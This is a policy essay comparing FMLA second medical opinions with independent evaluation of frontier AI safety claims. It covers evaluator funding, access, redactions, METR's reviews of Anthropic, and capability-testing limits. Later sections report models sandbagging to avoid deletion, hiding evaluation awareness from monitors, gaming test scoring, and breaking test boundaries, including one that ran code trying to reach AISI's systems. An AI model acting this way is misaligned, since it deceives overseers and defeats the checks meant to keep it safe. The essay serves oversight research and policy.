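Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, each of the largest companies would have paid about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

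A $10 million contribution would buy the computing credits for 25 investigations like METR's, though it would have to pay for staff too. The fund would also solve the free-rider problem, since nobody would have to wait for a bank or a member of the public to order a test.

As long as contributions are voluntary, a developer that disliked the fund's choices could stop paying. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. This would help the fund start quickly but could give the industry influence over its rules. If lawmakers made the contributions a compulsory levy, developers couldn't threaten to leave. Lawmakers could also fix the rate for several years so a developer couldn't use each budget to bargain for gentler reviews.

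A government agency could choose the reviewers instead. In June 2026, the European Union appointed 60 independent experts, no more than three from any one country, to the scientific panel whose warnings can prompt a Commission investigation. Developers don't appoint these experts, but The Next Web notes that the arrangement doesn't settle who would pay for the computing in a large investigation.

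Officials who assign evaluators could send a harsh one to a company that had displeased them, or a gentle one to a company they wanted to help. A random draw from a list of qualified evaluators would make this harder. An evaluator with a guaranteed fee might also do the minimum, so Gujarat's repeat measurements and pay for accuracy are worth copying along with its random assignment.

A compulsory fund that assigns reviewers at random would settle much of the conflict between matching the parties by role and matching them by wealth. Developers would pay into the fund because they have the money, but they would not choose the reviewer because their own claims are in question. This departs from the FMLA's rule that the employer pays for a second opinion, but keeps the idea that the claimant shouldn't choose the second doctor.

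### Insurers who bear the loss

Weil would rather require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer would examine the developer before setting a premium, and could hire specialist evaluators. If it underestimated the risk, it would have to pay the resulting claims. The insurer would be in much the same position as the employer under the FMLA, because it would lose money by accepting a bad safety claim and could afford to check. The developer would bear the cost through its premium.

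Fire insurers backed the creation of Underwriters Laboratories, a favorite example of IVO supporters, in 1894 because they wanted honest tests of electrical equipment that might burn down the buildings they covered. Manufacturers now pay for the tests. Weil thinks that arrangement works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt, so they demand safe products. But an AI model might help someone attack a company that has never used it, so customers have less reason to insist on careful testing.

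Insurance works less well for the worst disasters. An insurer with $10 billion to pay claims might cover a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million a year. The insurer therefore has a financial reason to care about only 1% of the risk.

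Weil acknowledges this limit and proposes several additions. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. All frontier developers could share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them caused, and the government could cover some losses beyond what insurers can pay. He also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security and containment, would make catastrophes less likely. This argument seems right for an AI agent that escapes a test environment, because small escapes may lead to insurance claims before a catastrophic one happens. It is less convincing for AI help with a biological weapon, because the first successful attack could be the catastrophe.

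Insurers also need someone to tell them how dangerous a model is. An argument for verification published in Fortune holds that frontier AI is difficult to insure today because insurers have no trusted outside assessments. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had a record of losses, and charged more when they were unsure. Mandatory insurance could therefore start before evaluation is mature, but the early premiums would be partly guesswork.

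### A ban on regular reviewers when there are few of them

The FMLA ordinarily bars an employer from choosing a second doctor whose services it regularly uses. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from hiring the same friendly evaluator every year. If a government chose the evaluator, the rule should still cover past work for the developer, since that work is more likely to make the evaluator lenient than its ties to the government are.

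There may be too few evaluators for this to work. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* lists Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute, which is a government body, as the most notable examples. According to Fortune, most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models. The pool of individuals is larger, since more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 supporting standards for independent evaluation. But many of them may lack the secure facilities, staff or experience to run a full review.

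Suppose three organizations are qualified, six developers each need one review a year, and no organization may review a developer it has worked for in the past three years. Each organization could take two developers a year. After three years, every organization would have reviewed every developer, so none would be eligible to do a review in the fourth.

A strict ban would also waste experience. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it may be better to assign an auditor for longer than a year where the auditor needs time to learn a client's business. AI evaluators probably also need time to learn a developer's systems before they can test them well.

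The FMLA's exception for rural areas, where specialists are scarce, suggests a way to handle the shortage of AI evaluators. Distance matters less in AI, since some evaluators can work remotely, but specialty matters more. An organization that is good at testing hacking ability may know little about biological weapons. A law could therefore bar developers from choosing evaluators they regularly use, except in fields where few others are qualified. It could still exclude a developer's own employees and shareholders in every field.

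Most specialties might qualify for the exception at present, which would leave the ban with little effect. The law could end the exception in each specialty once, say, five independent organizations were qualified. Existing evaluators should not control the body that decides who is qualified, because they would keep more of the work if few others qualified.

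## What the reviewer may see and publish

A reviewer with no ties to the developer can still reach the wrong conclusion if the developer withholds important records, and may be unable to explain even a correct conclusion in public. The FMLA limits what an employer learns about a worker's health but lets the second doctor see much more.

### Who sees a worker's medical records

The certification form may ask for details such as symptoms, hospital stays, prescribed medication and how long the condition will probably last, but it does not have to include a diagnosis. Human resources staff may call the provider's office to authenticate or clarify the form, but the worker's direct supervisor may not.

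The second doctor can get the relevant medical records, but the employer receives only the doctor's opinion. If a worker takes leave for depression, for example, the second doctor may read the psychiatrist's notes, while the employer learns little more than the fact that the worker can't do the job before May. The regulations require the employer to keep the opinion in a confidential file, separate from personnel records.

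These limits protect the worker's privacy. An employer needs to know whether the worker can work and when they will be back. A manager who also learned of a mental illness might hold it against the worker, and other workers might then go without leave they need rather than reveal why they need it.

AI review could work in a similar way, with an expert reading the AI developer's confidential records and the public getting the expert's conclusion. But under today's voluntary arrangements, a developer can withhold records from the reviewer and often redact the reviewer's report. A worker seeking medical leave can't withhold relevant records and still insist on the leave, or edit the second doctor's opinion before the employer reads it.

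### What a developer protects

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information from the public. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Developers also guard a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who stole them could run the model without the developer's monitoring and remove its safeguards.

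Medical privacy protects the employee, but an AI developer's secrets protect different people depending on what is kept secret. Secrecy about how a model might help someone make weapons protects the public, so even the developer's critics should want it. Secrecy about training methods mainly protects the company from its competitors. A company could also call something a trade secret because it is embarrassing, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the claim was legitimate without seeing the material.

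Developers have reason to worry that a reviewer could leak their secrets. A nonprofit that holds secrets from several developers is an attractive target, and METR (2026) described two security incidents in its own systems that year. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used up a substantial amount of credits. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security.

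Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, at the company's offices and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarize material that is too sensitive to share directly. The reviewer would then have to trust the model that wrote the summary, which is awkward if that model is itself under review.

### What each kind of access can show

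A reviewer who uses the public version of a model learns what an ordinary customer can get it to do. If the model won't explain how to make a toxin, the reviewer can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards are blocking the answer. Testing a version without the safeguards would help the reviewer find out.

| Access | What the reviewer can learn | What the reviewer may still miss |
|---|---|---|
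| Public version | What an ordinary user can get the model to do | Abilities that the safeguards hide |
| Version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards | Abilities that the tester failed to elicit |
| Raw reasoning | Whether the model writes about deceiving people or being tested | Reasoning that the model doesn't write down |
| Early versions and training records | Whether training encouraged bad behavior or taught the model to hide it | Errors and gaps in the records |
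| Internal records and staff interviews | Whether the company's account matches what its employees saw | Problems that employees don't know about or won't discuss |

Developers already grant some of this access. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer.

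Internal records can change a reviewer's conclusion even if the model's behavior looks good. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. One question was whether training had penalized the models for writing down bad intentions. Such training might teach a model to stop mentioning its intentions without giving them up, so the absence of bad intentions in its written reasoning would be less reassuring.

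Anthropic first answered that this training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. METR could hardly have discovered this by using the model. The example also shows that answers to a questionnaire can be wrong even when the developer is honest, as Anthropic appears to have been.

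METR then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check on a large company, but interviewing people separately is a good way to test the official account.

### Four levels of assurance

Two reviewers can both report that they found no serious danger even though one checked far more than the other. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to make this difference visible.

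At AAL-1, the reviewer relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues describe this level as the best practice had reached at the time and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, the reviewer sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and looks at risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

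AAL-3 and AAL-4 require still more, and Brundage and colleagues think neither is feasible yet. At AAL-4, the reviewer could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. An FMLA second opinion falls well short of this, because the second doctor usually trusts that the first doctor's records are genuine and that the patient is describing the symptoms honestly.

If every published review stated its level, readers would know how much to rely on it. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to expire when one of them no longer holds. For example, a review of a model's safeguards might expire when the company changes the software around the model. Recertification is a simple version of this in medical leave, though the worker's own doctor does the new check. A higher level of access doesn't guarantee a correct result, because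 a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

### Reviewers inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026 that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without the risk of a veto.

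SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working with Anthropic as evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's, but acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what they should see or how they should report their findings.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has its own agreed scope. Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens inside the company and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it.

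In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff will review the scope and quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which is when a model games its scoring instead of doing the task. This is like asking a second doctor whether the first doctor's examination could have found the illness.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
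|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access for six people | A separate agreed scope for each assessor |
| Length | Ongoing, under Anthropic's September commitment | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Publication | No veto by Anthropic | Assessors publish independently |
| Redactions | Anthropic may require some, and METR may disclose that it did | OpenAI may remove confidential information |

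OpenAI's program is narrower than the one its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman had offered outside researchers "employee level" access, and that many AI safety researchers think the pilot falls far short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot doesn't meet the pledge but welcomes its credible partners and worthwhile investigations, which OpenAI accepted voluntarily.

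An FMLA second doctor answers a limited question, so a narrow scope isn't a defect in itself. But the claim in dispute determines the doctor's question. If the scope of a safety review requires the developer's agreement, the developer can keep reviewers from examining the claim outsiders doubt most.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before they become public. A delay makes sense if a finding would teach attackers how to get around a safeguard, but less sense if it shows that a safety claim is wrong, because customers would keep relying on the claim in the meantime. For most findings, a law for AI could set a limit as short as the five business days the FMLA allows for giving the worker a copy of a second opinion, with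 a longer limit for flaws that attackers could exploit.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's safety claims

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. These reviews are the closest existing match to a second opinion on a written safety claim. METR mostly examined Anthropic's argument and evidence, but it also drew on its own tests of the models.

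| Published | Claim under review | METR's view of the claim | METR's main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 is a very low risk | Agreed | The models might hide bad intentions more easily than Anthropic thought |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 is a very low but not negligible risk | Agreed | The tests might have missed bad behavior |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research | Agreed | Anthropic's evidence was inadequate |
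| November 2026 | Catastrophic risk from automated research was low for the models of July 15 | Agreed | The models might already have crossed an early warning threshold |

For the March review, METR read the full report, including five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. The extra information sometimes favored Anthropic. The company had scanned its training tasks for ones that rewarded models for seeking power, and it told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. But Anthropic had also asked people to check those tasks, which looked no more worrying than the rest. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR therefore downgraded its concern about the scan from significant to minor.

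METR remained uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide goals Anthropic didn't intend. The model may have recognized that some of the tests were artificial. In its own tests, METR had also caught the model cheating in 19 runs, compared with 5 for the previous model, though it hadn't checked the two models the same way.

The May review shows that a safety conclusion can depend heavily on evidence the public can't inspect. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate its research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, a crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all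 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have looked unanimously reassuring.

Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also noted that contacting only the employees who gave worrying answers could bias the results toward lower risk, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them.

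METR published its original review beside an updated one that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and recommended that readers use the original (METR, 2026). This is a good practice for any reviewer, because the developer gets a chance to correct its report and the public can still see what was wrong with it.

METR's agreement with Anthropic also depended partly on evidence from after the model's release. METR (2026) wrote in March that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. In May, it wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on the evidence in the company's report alone. A reviewer who had to give a second opinion before release might therefore have rejected the claim or asked for much more evidence.

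### When the reviewer sees more than it can publish

In the earlier reviews, Anthropic had considerable power over publication but made little use of it. It could have vetoed the May review but didn't, and it removed nothing. The same was true in October 2026 of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review for METR that used only the company's internal report.

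METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This time, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

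More access can therefore make a report harder for outsiders to check. A reviewer with only public information can publish everything it used, but one that has read a developer's most valuable secrets may have to ask readers to trust its judgment. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, and helping rivals move faster could be dangerous, but readers can't judge whether each redaction was necessary.

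*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what the public version of Anthropic's August report left out. That version said that AI was making the company's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but it didn't show how close the estimate was to two.

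In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July. Readers would not have learned of this disagreement if METR had published only a verdict that the risk was low. An FMLA second opinion can be brief because the employer mainly needs to know whether and when the worker can work, but people who have to prepare for more capable models also need to know how close the current ones are to a threshold.

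METR's 2025 and March 2026 reviews offer a partial remedy. They assessed the redactions Anthropic had made to its own reports, so a reader who can't see a redacted passage can at least learn whether an independent expert considers the redaction reasonable. In March, METR found that publishing the five redacted passages would have done the company some harm without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. But it thought Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little harm.

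### Access that depends on goodwill

Fear of losing access can make any evaluator cautious, including METR. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But a bank supervisor's access comes from the law, so the bank can't withdraw it.

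Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to decline the work under the standards for accountants. AI companies also give METR access to their models and tokens, the units in which they measure use. These ties would worry anyone who wanted an independent second opinion, though they don't show that METR has softened a finding.

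METR's record is the best reply. It publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, and Anthropic gave it more access in October, so criticism evidently didn't end the relationship. But in each of the four reviews in the table, METR agreed that the risk was low, so Anthropic has not yet had to decide whether to keep a reviewer that called one of its models too dangerous to use.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that if reviewers publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can judge whether they did a good job, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so she is partly defending her own approach. Her argument is convincing when reviewers can publish most of their evidence. But publishing gives much less protection in a case like the October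 assessment, where Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

Cotra also doubts that verifying companies' claims should be the main task now. She thinks their claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, and that outside researchers should concentrate on producing new evidence. The FMLA procedure avoids this vagueness because the worker's doctor must state on the form how long the condition will last and what the worker can't do. A law that gave the public a right to second opinions on AI would first need to make developers state their claims just as specifically.

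Apollo Research has secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, and it considers this right essential to the pilot. If OpenAI refused it an important record, Apollo Research could presumably tell the public that the refusal had weakened its conclusion. This would discourage unreasonable refusals, but it wouldn't get Apollo Research the record.

Under the FMLA, a worker who blocks the second doctor's access to relevant records can lose the leave. An equivalent rule for AI would treat a safety claim as unsupported if the developer refused to let the reviewer see relevant evidence. Illinois will give its compliance auditors a legal right to the materials they reasonably need. Reviewers who test models need a similar right, and they should keep it after an unfavorable report.

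Lawmakers would also have to decide who settles disputes over redactions. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors publish a redacted report while giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator with the full version could check whether the redacted evidence supported the published conclusion and order the developer to restore passages it had removed only to avoid embarrassment.

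## Why a model's capabilities are harder to verify than a patient's condition

An FMLA second opinion and an outside review of an AI safety claim can both start from a claim of inability. The worker's doctor certifies that the worker can't do the job, and the developer states that its model can't, for example, help an amateur make a toxin. In both cases, an examiner who overlooks a real ability errs in the claimant's favor. But the second doctor considers one person, one job and a limited period, while the AI reviewer has to consider what a model could do for any user, with any tools, for as long as people can use it.

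| | Second medical opinion | Test of a model's capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can this worker do this job? | Could anyone use this model to do something dangerous? |
| Conditions | The worker's own duties | Any prompts, tools and computing budget a user might have |
| Period | The leave on the form | As long as the model is available, including with tools nobody has built yet |
| Repeat examinations | One patient, whose condition may have changed | Identical copies of the model |
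| Methods | Licensed doctors, often with shared diagnostic criteria | Few agreed standards and no general license |

Doctors sometimes face a similar problem. No scan or blood test measures pain directly, so a doctor judging a bad back depends heavily on what the patient reports. A worker who gets migraines may have no symptoms on the day of the appointment. Some patients exaggerate, and a doctor who suspects this can compare results that should agree, such as how far the patient can raise a leg while lying down and while sitting. A mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty, because anxiety or a misunderstood instruction can also cause one.

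A model can fail a task and then complete it a minute later because the examiner reworded the prompt or gave it a tool for running code. A physical limit, such as a broken leg that keeps someone from climbing a ladder, usually doesn't change with the examiner's wording.

### How the setup changes the score

The software around a model, which OpenAI calls the harness, gives the model tools, tracks its work and lets it recover from mistakes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that a model may finish a long task in a harness that saves its progress and retries failed actions, but never finish it in a simpler one. A harness can also use compaction, which condenses earlier parts of a long session so that the model can keep working without losing track. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated hacking exercises with compaction, so a tester who left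 it out would have underestimated the model.

OpenAI advises choosing the test setup to suit the claim. To find out what a model can do, testers should use the strongest setup a capable user could plausibly build. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test safeguards, they should attack as hard as a realistic adversary would. When experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, they built a harness that reused one successful workaround across many hacking requests. A tester who only typed harmful requests one at a time might have concluded that the safeguards worked.

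OpenAI also asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding agent, so it has a stake in the advice it gives. The advice has some credibility because stronger elicitation can make the company's models look more dangerous, but high scores also help sell a model.

Computing budget matters as much as software. Testers measure it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated how long a hacking task could be, in hours of a skilled person's time, before a model's success rate fell below 80%. For frontier models, the estimate was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The longest task in this set was 12 hours, according to an earlier AISI analysis, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation. But even a rough sevenfold difference could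 change a decision about whether to release a model.

Longer tasks take more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts them off first. AISI estimates that an AI agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task and billions for a week's work. One AISI exercise, a simulated attack on a company's network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported that every model failed.

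AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no computing budget at which performance leveled off on that network or on a simulated industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in computing added about the same amount of progress. According to OpenAI, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

More computing power doesn't help in every case. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much more computing power than usual on five public tests.

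| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
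| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software tests already had large budgets, so their small gains are not surprising. The HealthBench result is more informative, because a budget 625 times the usual one made almost no difference. The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. Because the gains differ so much, a reviewer can't apply a standard correction to a low-budget score.

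Feedback also affects how much a model gains from extra attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the models submit further answers raised their scores by about 25 points when the testers told them whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they didn't. Hackers often get this kind of feedback from the task itself, since a stolen password either opens the account or doesn't. Someone trying to make a toxin may wait days for an ambiguous result. AISI suspects that extra computing helps less where feedback is slow or noisy, so it may matter more in tests of hacking than in tests of biological weapons work.

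A capability claim can also become false without any change to the model. As computing gets cheaper, a hobbyist may be able to afford computing that only a large organization can afford today. A worker's doctor can check for changes in the worker's condition by examining the worker again, but a reviewer of a model would have to track the prices and tools available to everyone who might use it.

### What success and failure can show

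A tester who sees a model break into a well-protected system knows that the model can do it, but a failed attempt shows only that the model failed with those tools, prompts and budget. The Frontier Model Forum lists treating "absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the common mistakes in arguments for a model's safety. OpenAI recommends that reports call a score a lower bound if it is still rising at the largest budget tested.

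The FMLA has a version of this asymmetry. In the regulations' example, playing in one softball game may cast doubt on a worker's claim to need leave after knee surgery. An appointment at which the worker barely bends the knee is weaker evidence that the worker needs leave, because the worker may be having a bad day or exaggerating.

A model can score low for reasons unrelated to its ability. It may refuse a request it could have fulfilled, or the task may be broken. In one AISI hacking test, a setup error made the task impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to reach AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. A failing score would not have measured the model's hacking ability, and it would have left out this behavior, which was the most worrying part of the test.

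A model's successes also need checking. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests. According to OpenAI, the estimate fell to about 6 hours without those successes. A model can also succeed by luck, so McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two separate runs.

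A reviewer can usually check whether a model's success was genuine by reading the record of the run and repeating it. The record of a failed run may show a missing tool or an early cutoff, but it can't rule out that a more skilled tester would have gotten the model to succeed. A person who doubts a safety claim therefore needs one good demonstration, while the developer needs evidence that every realistic approach would fail.

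### Testing many copies

Models are much easier to examine than patients in one respect, because testers can copy them. A second doctor may see a worker weeks after the first, when the injury has partly healed, and usually gets one appointment. Two evaluators can examine the same model on the same day. Each run can start from the same state, with no memory of earlier tests, so the model doesn't get tired or learn the questions. McFadyen and colleagues ran each of the six models ten times on each of 398 tasks, nearly 24,000 runs in all.

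Copies of a model let testers find abilities that show up only occasionally. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 1% of attempts. A tester who tries 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing no success (0.99²⁰), while one who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. OpenAI points out that a low success rate may still be dangerous if repeated attempts are affordable. At $5 per attempt, a success from this model would cost $500 on average.

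Testers can also change one condition and hold everything else fixed. For example, they can give the same model the same task with and without a web browser and attribute any consistent difference to the browser. A doctor who compares a patient with and without a painkiller has to allow for everything else that changed between the two visits.

Repeating a test, however, removes only the effect of luck. If the task needs a tool that the test harness lacks, the model will fail every time. Repeating another team's test also requires a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which the Frontier Model Forum says are often difficult to get.

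Testing a model can also endanger outsiders, which a medical examination rarely does. Some hacking tests lower a model's safeguards to measure its underlying ability. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two of its outside testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of such tests. Reviewers need a secure place to push a model to its limits, so requiring more thorough testing could reduce the number of organizations able to do it.

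### When the model recognizes the test

A patient always knows when they are being examined, and doctors allow for this, but AI testers would often prefer that the model not know it is being tested. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, can distort the result. In a test of conduct, the model may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In a test of ability, it may deliberately do worse, which researchers call sandbagging. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from a policy institute, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing result to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

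Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers a range of pre-release tests, and 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the most striking figure. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and still act as it would have anyway, so the 96% figure doesn't mean that 96% of the results were false. The figure would be more informative beside the rate in ordinary use, because a model that suspects a test everywhere can't tell tests from real work. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment that measured this ability. Given a record of a test and a record of real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test record as more likely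 to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Today's models are far more capable and may well do better.

Testers have little evidence on what they most need to know, which is how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic found that this awareness seemed to shape a real choice in 43% of its audit records for Mythos 5.2, up from about a third for three earlier models. But in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic barely estimated the size or direction of these changes. The audit would make the model look safer than it is if awareness made it more careful, but could make it look less safe if awareness led it to experiment more freely because nothing seemed to be at stake.

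Reviewers who read what a model writes before it answers can still miss that it has recognized a test. In AISI tests that IAPS cites, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing such awareness, which would make it harder to detect as the stakes rise.

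Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5 shows how hard such results are to interpret. The testers indicated to the model that high scores might cause the developer to remove its abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 answered almost everything correctly anyway, so there was little sign of sandbagging. But in 52% of these runs, its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognized a test of its alignment, compared with none of the comparison runs. Like the doctor's leg test, Apollo Research's comparison looks for a difference where an honest subject should show none, but here even a good result has two possible explanations. The model may have had no tendency to sandbag, or it may have recognized a trap and avoided it.

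Researchers study sandbagging by creating it on purpose. They either instruct a model to underperform or train it to answer correctly only when the prompt contains a certain password, a method known as password locking. Other testers, who don't have the password, then try to recover the ability. Because the researchers know what they hid, they can check which techniques find it.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning, or further training, as a strong method that can recover a hidden ability from a few correct examples. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) cites a model whose hidden coding ability came back only with fine-tuning. It explains that prompts can show only how the existing model responds, while fine-tuning changes the model and can expose abilities that no test of the unchanged version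 would.

Medical examinations have no close equivalent to fine-tuning, which partly makes up for a model's lack of cooperation. But the developer has to let the reviewer train the model, which is more access than many evaluators get. Fine-tuning may also teach the model a new ability instead of uncovering an old one, though this is less likely with only a few examples. And it may restore full performance more easily in a model that researchers trained to underperform than in one that learned to do so by itself.

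### What a second test adds

Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous, and a test misses 30% of the dangerous ones but never flags a safe one. Out of 1,000 models, the test would catch 70 of the 100 dangerous ones and pass the other 30, along with all 900 safe models. A model that passes therefore has a 30 in 930 chance of being dangerous, or about 3.2%.

A second test can reduce this further, but the size of the reduction depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

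| Tests passed | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a passing model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 30 | 900 | 3.2% |
| Two tests with independent errors | 9 | 900 | 1.0% |
| Two tests, where the second catches half of what the first missed | 15 | 900 | 1.6% |
| Two tests with the same blind spots | 30 | 900 | 3.2% |

In the last case, the second test costs as much as the first and adds nothing except confidence that nobody should have.

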